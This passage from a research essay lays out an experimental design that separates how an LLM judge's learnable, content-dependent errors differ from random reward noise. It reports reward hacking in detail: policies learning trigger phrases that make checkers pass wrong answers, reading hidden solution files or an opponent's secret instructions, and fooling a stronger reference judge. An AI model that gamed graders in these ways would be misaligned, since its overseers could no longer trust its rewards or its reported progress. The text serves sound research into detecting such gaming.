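Errors that repeat don't always do more harm than arbitrary ones, however. Egashira and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and Kang (2026) in which the errors were in the answer key instead of the verdicts. Random answers in the key made performance collapse, while wrong answers written by another language model only reduced the gains. But even random errors in the key repeat, because a wrong key affects every response to its question and the correct answer is marked wrong each time. Corrupting the key is therefore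 a different treatment from flipping verdicts one by one, and neither should be used as a control in place of the other.

### Why random flips are the wrong control for gaming

Two arms with the same false positive rate at the start of training may not stay equal, because a model can't learn to trigger random flips. If both start at 20%, the arm with random flips will stay there, while the judge's rate will rise, perhaps to 60%, if the model discovers a flaw in the judge. The judge arm will then show more gaming, but this result was almost certain before the experiment began.

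Such a comparison changes two things at once, because one arm has an outcome reward with added random errors and the other has a judge with systematic errors. The 40-point difference could come from the judge's lack of grounding or from the pattern in its errors. Random flips show how much a given amount of noise slows learning, but they can't show what would have happened with a checker whose errors were learnable.

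Outcome checkers do have learnable errors, as incomplete test suites and the digit verifier used by Moya and colleagues show. The experiment therefore needs a control arm with systematic errors planted in the outcome checker, which could, for example, also pass any response containing a certain phrase. If the FPR in that arm also rises from 20% to 60%, the pattern in the errors is enough to explain the gap. If it rises much less, even though the planted error was as easy to learn as the judge's, something else about the judge must contribute.

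Making the planted error "as easy to learn" as the judge's is demanding. Going by the experiments above, the two should match in at least three respects: how often the starting model produces the pattern, how reliably the pattern earns a pass, and whether it goes with correct or incorrect responses. Planting a phrase like "let me verify" would make the outcome arm look safe, whereas one like "reason step by" would make it look hopeless. The experimenter needs the oracle reward to measure these properties in the judge. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete training record can't be used by itself to identify which accepted responses are wrong.

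### Whether judges are more exploitable by nature

A defender of the plain comparison can reply that this control removes the effect under study. An answer checker looks only at the final answer, so starting a response with "Certainly" has no effect on it, whereas a judge reads the whole response and may be swayed by anything in it. If that makes a judge's errors easier to learn, then this is part of what it means for a reward to lack grounding.

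The reply is sound for the total effect, but it is weaker as a general claim about judges because their exploitability varies so much. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a half-billion-parameter judge called xVerify accepted each of the 14 planted strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. All of the judges in that study, including the exploitable ones, saw the reference answer, but they differed in how they used it.

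It is better to measure exploitability in both arms than to make it part of the definition of either. One way to do this before training is to measure exposure, by listing the wrong responses the starting model already produces and checking how often each reward accepts them. If the checker has no loophole the model can reach and the judge has several, that is evidence for the reply, at least for that pair. If both have loopholes, any difference in gaming must come from how many there are and how easily the model finds them, which an outcome arm with planted errors can test.

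## A design that separates grounding from signal statistics

The larger experiment proposed below has six arms. It includes an outcome arm with planted errors, and it also varies random noise and the number of grades. Most of its parts come from published experiments, but none of the studies described so far ran all six arms.

### Six arms

The example uses mathematics problems that the model solves about 30% of the time, and GRPO with eight responses per problem. The judge reads the problem and the response, but not the answer key, and scores the response from 1 to 10. Before training, the experimenter samples a few thousand responses from the starting model and sets a passing score. Suppose the judge, with this passing score, passes 20% of wrong responses and fails 15% of correct ones, while the answer checker makes no errors on the same sample.

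| Arm | Reward |
|---|---|
| A | The checker's verdict |
| B | The checker's verdict, with 20% of the 0s and 15% of the 1s flipped at random, separately for each response |
| C | The judge's score, turned into pass or fail |
| D | The judge's score as given |
| E | The checker's verdict, with planted errors that depend on what the response contains, at the same two rates when training starts |
| F | The judge's pass-or-fail verdicts, shuffled among responses to the same problem that are equally correct |

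Arm F shuffles the judge's verdicts within each group, separately for correct and wrong responses. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and the judge passes one of them and two of the six wrong ones. The trainer also passes one correct response and two wrong ones, but picks them at random. The group still has three passes and five fails, so the two possible advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, as in arm C. But a wrong response can no longer improve its chances of passing by containing something the judge likes. Although the shuffle uses the checker's labels, the shuffled rewards track correctness no more closely than the judge's own verdicts do. In the roughly 20% of groups here with only one correct response, there is no other correct response to swap verdicts with, so some false negatives remain tied to content.

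Arm E can use keyword errors like those Egashira and colleagues planted. If a pattern appears in 25% of wrong responses and the checker passes 80% of those, the false positive rate is 20%. To create false negatives, the checker can fail correct answers that use a particular layout.

One planted pattern is probably too few for arm E. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* repeated two training runs with an added rule that rejected the pattern the model had exploited first. The model exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. A judge with several loopholes therefore gives a model more ways to succeed than a checker with one, so arm E needs about as many planted patterns as the judge has known loopholes.

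### What each comparison isolates

Suppose the final accuracies, measured with an independent oracle, are 72% in A, 68% in B, 67% in F, 55% in E, 52% in C and 46% in D. These figures are invented to show how to read the results.

| Comparison | What differs | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| B with A | Random errors | 4 points |
| F with B | Whether errors cluster on certain problems | 1 point |
| C with F | Whether errors depend on the content of the response | 15 points |
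| D with C | Ten grades instead of two | 6 points |
| C with E | A learned judge instead of a flawed checker | 3 points |

The first four losses add up to the 26 points between A and D, the total effect a two-arm experiment would have measured. In this example, more than half of that effect comes from the tie between errors and content. Arm E reproduces most of this loss without any judge, finishing 12 points below F. That leaves only 3 points for anything else that distinguishes a learned judge from a flawed checker.

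The comparison of D with C is fair only if both arms have about the same share of informative groups. At a 30% success rate, about 98% of groups in C are informative, so D can have only slightly more. On much harder problems, the experimenter would have to thin the judge's signal in D to match C. The 6 points also apply only to this judge, since ten grades from a less biased one might do less harm.

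### What each view predicts

The experimenter can't distinguish gaming from slow learning by accuracy alone, and should also track how much the pass rate of wrong responses rises after training starts. This rate can't rise in B, where the flip rates are fixed, so B is informative only about accuracy.

| View | Accuracy | Rise in wrong responses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates explain the gap | B, F, C and E all fall below A by about the same amount | Little or none in any arm |
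| Learnable errors explain it | C and E fall well below B and F | Similar in C and E |
| Fine grades explain it | D falls well below C, and C stays close to F | Much larger in D than in C |
| Lack of grounding explains it | C falls well below E | Larger in C than in E |
| The amount of optimization explains it | Gaps shrink when the arms have the same KL distance | The same in all arms that can show a rise, at equal KL distance |

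The experimenter can calculate D's pass rate by applying C's passing score to the logged scores, even though D never trains on the resulting pass/fail verdicts.

The views can all be partly right, as in the invented results. A gap between C and E would prove that grounding matters only if the planted errors were as easy to learn as the judge's errors, so the experimenter should check how quickly the model picked up each pattern in E.

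### Arms that researchers have already run together

The nearest published match is the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which includes versions of A, B and E. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, while keyword errors led to a plateau or collapse. But the researchers didn't match the initial rates of the two error types, and they had no judge arm, so the experiment can't compare a flawed checker with a learned judge.

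Plesner and colleagues trained models on clean test results, flipped test results and a language model's predictions of the results. These three conditions resemble A, B and C, except that the rate and pattern of flips weren't matched to the language model's errors. Huang and colleagues compared A with several versions of C. In the robot experiment by Luo and colleagues, the task-completion reward corresponds to A and the Robometer score to D. Gupta and Joshi list a study that added random flips to both rule-based rewards and reward models. None of these experiments includes a version of F, so the comparison that most directly tests whether content matters is still missing.

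### When to match the error rates

Suppose the model in arm C learns to trigger the judge's errors, and the FPR rises from 20% to 60%. If the experimenter raises the flip rate in arm B to 60% as well, the same share of wrong responses will pass in both arms, and the experimenter will have removed the gap in gaming. The new flips also cut J in arm B from 0.65 to 0.25, so the model in B learns more slowly because of what the model in C did.

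Matching only at the start has the opposite problem, because by the end of training C differs from B in the number of false positives as well as their pattern.

It is better to run B with both fixed and changing flip rates and report both results. The experimenter can run C first, recording its FPR and FNR every 25 steps, then run B once with flip rates fixed at C's initial values and once with rates that follow the record. The drop in performance from A to the fixed-rate run is due to the judge's initial noise. Any further drop in the run with changing rates is due to the additional errors, whatever their cause. If C performs worse still, the particular habits the model learned must have done harm that the number of errors doesn't explain.

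A judge's FPR can also rise without any gaming. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier with no reference answer rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Its FPR therefore rose from 32% to 83%, although nobody had trained the models against it. Stronger models presumably make more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that FPR rises similarly during training, because the measurement came from outside reinforcement learning.

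Arm F can help separate this drift from gaming, because its model gets better at mathematics without being rewarded for high judge scores. If the judge's FPR rises from 20% to 30% in F and from 20% to 60% in C, then about 10 of the 40 points in C are probably drift. The experimenter should compare the two models when they are equally accurate, since a better model is likely to make more convincing mistakes.

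### An oracle that no arm trains on

If the answer checker that rewards arm A is also the oracle, the training reward in A always equals the oracle reward. Arm A then cannot show gaming, however many loopholes the checker has. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems. An experimenter who also used those tests as the oracle would have counted the inflation as progress.

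Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor using only the training record would raise the alarm equally often whether or not some accepted responses were wrong, so examining the training data more closely doesn't solve the problem.

One solution is to use a second checker that none of the arms trains on and test it against human marking. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports that its checker agreed with the researchers on 195 of 200 responses, which they marked by hand without seeing the checker's verdicts. On the other five, the checker was too strict, rejecting correct answers written outside the required box.

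For arm A, the experimenter should also have people mark a random sample of accepted responses as right or wrong. If 20% of the accepted responses are wrong, a sample of 400 estimates that share with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Markers shouldn't know which arm a response came from.

Another way to detect gaming is to plant an opportunity for it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games and a simulated file system. In some games, a hidden file contained the solution, and a program recorded a hack whenever the model read it. Other hacks included exploiting a bug in the game's code. Each attempt consisted of three games in a row. Across 12 models, the average share of attempts with at least one hack ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%.

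Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won games in which it didn't hack, which gives some measure of skill apart from gaming. But their method counts only planted hacks, and a model's rate on one hack poorly predicts its rate on another. One model read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of attempts but the hidden solution in only 10%. In a mathematics experiment, the planted hack could be a hint with a wrong answer, because a program can easily detect when a model has copied it.

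Using a language model as the oracle is less safe. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two language-model judges gave the same verdict on whether a run involved hacking 93.6% of the time. On 25 difficult cases that people had labeled, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, but differed from the human label in 5 of the 23. The researchers chose these cases partly because the judges had disagreed, so the overall error rate is probably lower, but agreement between two judges doesn't establish that they are right.

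A policy can also learn to fool the oracle without training on it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against a judge that reasons before scoring produced responses that also fooled the stronger reference judge. If that happened here, the comparison would show little gaming in the arm where the policy had found the most general trick.

### What to record during training

Error rates can change during training, so the experimenter has to measure them on the model's own outputs throughout. Egashira and colleagues did this without extra samples by calculating both rates from the 256 responses that each training step already produced. They used new problems at every step, so repeated problems didn't distort the estimates. If 30% of the responses are correct, about 180 are wrong. A false positive rate of 20% then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points per step,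 or 1 point over ten steps, if the errors are independent. Responses to the same problem often share errors, which makes the estimates less precise.

The experimenter should report accuracy as well as FPR, because the two can lead to different conclusions. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an error-free one on every tenth step. For errors that had previously caused a plateau, accuracy then recovered most of the way to the clean run. But in most cases the faulty checker's FPR still rose to 1, because the model had learned both to include the trigger and to solve the problem. An experimenter would infer severe gaming from the FPR alone and almost none from accuracy alone.

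To check that the arms are still comparable, the experimenter should also record the share of informative groups, the reward variance within groups and the KL distance from the starting model.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi ends with a reporting protocol that covers much of the rest of the design. Under it, researchers should give the verifier's exact version and settings, including how it extracts answers, and report false positive and false negative rates separately on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They should test any model-based verifier with adversarial inputs and report the oracle reward beside the training reward for the best and final checkpoints. They should also use several seeds or report a measure of variance, and include more than one model family, baselines that reward random responses or mere formatting, and benchmarks newer than the model. The verdicts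 and code should be released.

### Random rewards and the choice of model

The design includes the random-reward baseline and the second model family because of a dispute over Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained this model with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward was based on the correct answers. Rewarding selected wrong answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any response with a boxed answer raised it by 13.8.

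These results would spoil the six-arm experiment. If random rewards produce 21.4 of the 29.1 points, only 7.7 points depend on whether the verdicts are right. Training with a bad judge and with a perfect checker could then give similar accuracy, and the experimenter might conclude that errors hardly matter. A seventh arm with random rewards reveals this problem by showing how much accuracy the model gains when J is 0. Scoring this arm's responses with the judge also shows whether the judge's FPR changes when its scores don't affect the model's rewards.

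Researchers disagree about why random rewards worked. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it, and those answers were far more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

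The researchers attribute the increase to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.6 can rise by at most 0.12 in one round of updates, but a token with probability 0.02 can rise by only 0.004. Random rewards can raise or lower the probability of either token, but the limit lets common tokens gain more than rare ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. When they removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

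*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems before. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On generated calculation problems that couldn't have leaked, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence from inside the network, including layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers.

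In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither explanation is complete. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Chen, Li and colleagues cite another team that found no consistent gain from random rewards and attributed the earlier results to details of the algorithms and the evaluation.

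The size of the original gain is in doubt too. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, mentions criticism that the starting accuracy should have been 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the final accuracies stayed the same, the gains would shrink to about 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct ones. These estimates are rough because a different evaluation method could also change the final accuracies.

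The experimenter can take precautions without settling the dispute. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Testing on new problems therefore removes much of the difficulty. Testing a second model family guards against the rest, since a habit like writing Python may help one family and hurt another. Researchers rarely take this second precaution. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, though some also used others.

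### How many runs each arm needs

The same reward can produce very different results with different random seeds. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a pass-or-fail judge in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. A researcher who did only one run would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

Suppose the comparison arm had no collapses in 10 runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both arms were equally likely to collapse. For 5 in 10 against 0 in 10, this probability is about 0.03, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a difference. For 3 in 5 against 0 in 5, it is about 0.17, even though the collapse rate is higher. With three runs per arm, it is 0.10 even if every run in one arm collapses and none in the other does.

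If all five comparisons in the table above are tested, a standard correction (Holm's) requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.01. Six collapses in 10 against none gives 0.011, so the experimenter would need seven. It therefore makes sense to name one main comparison before training, and C against F is a good choice because it holds the most fixed.

It can also help to pair the runs by starting every arm from the same saved model, using the same seed for the order of the problems, and comparing the arms within each seed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did this for 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their set of problems. In seven pairs, exploitation occurred only in the run with hard problems, and in no pair did it occur only in the run with easy ones (p = 0.016). But the 24 runs used only three starting models, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent runs would.

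Showing that two arms are equal takes many more runs than showing that they differ. If C and E each collapse in 5 of 10 runs, a rough 95% interval for the difference in their collapse rates is −44 to +44 percentage points, which is too wide to support the claim that a flawed checker is as easy to game as a judge. Accuracy and FPR contain more information than a count of collapses, but the experimenter should still plot every run, because an average over five collapsed runs and five healthy ones doesn't describe either group.

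The experiment takes a manageable amount of compute with small models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps in an average of 4.8 hours on one GPU. At 10 seeds each, the six arms, the second version of B and the random-reward arm would need 80 runs, or about 380 GPU hours for each model family. An experimenter with less compute could first run A, C, E and F with all 10 seeds, which would take about half the time. Those four arms can show whether the judge's errors do harm because of their content and whether a flawed checker's errors do too.
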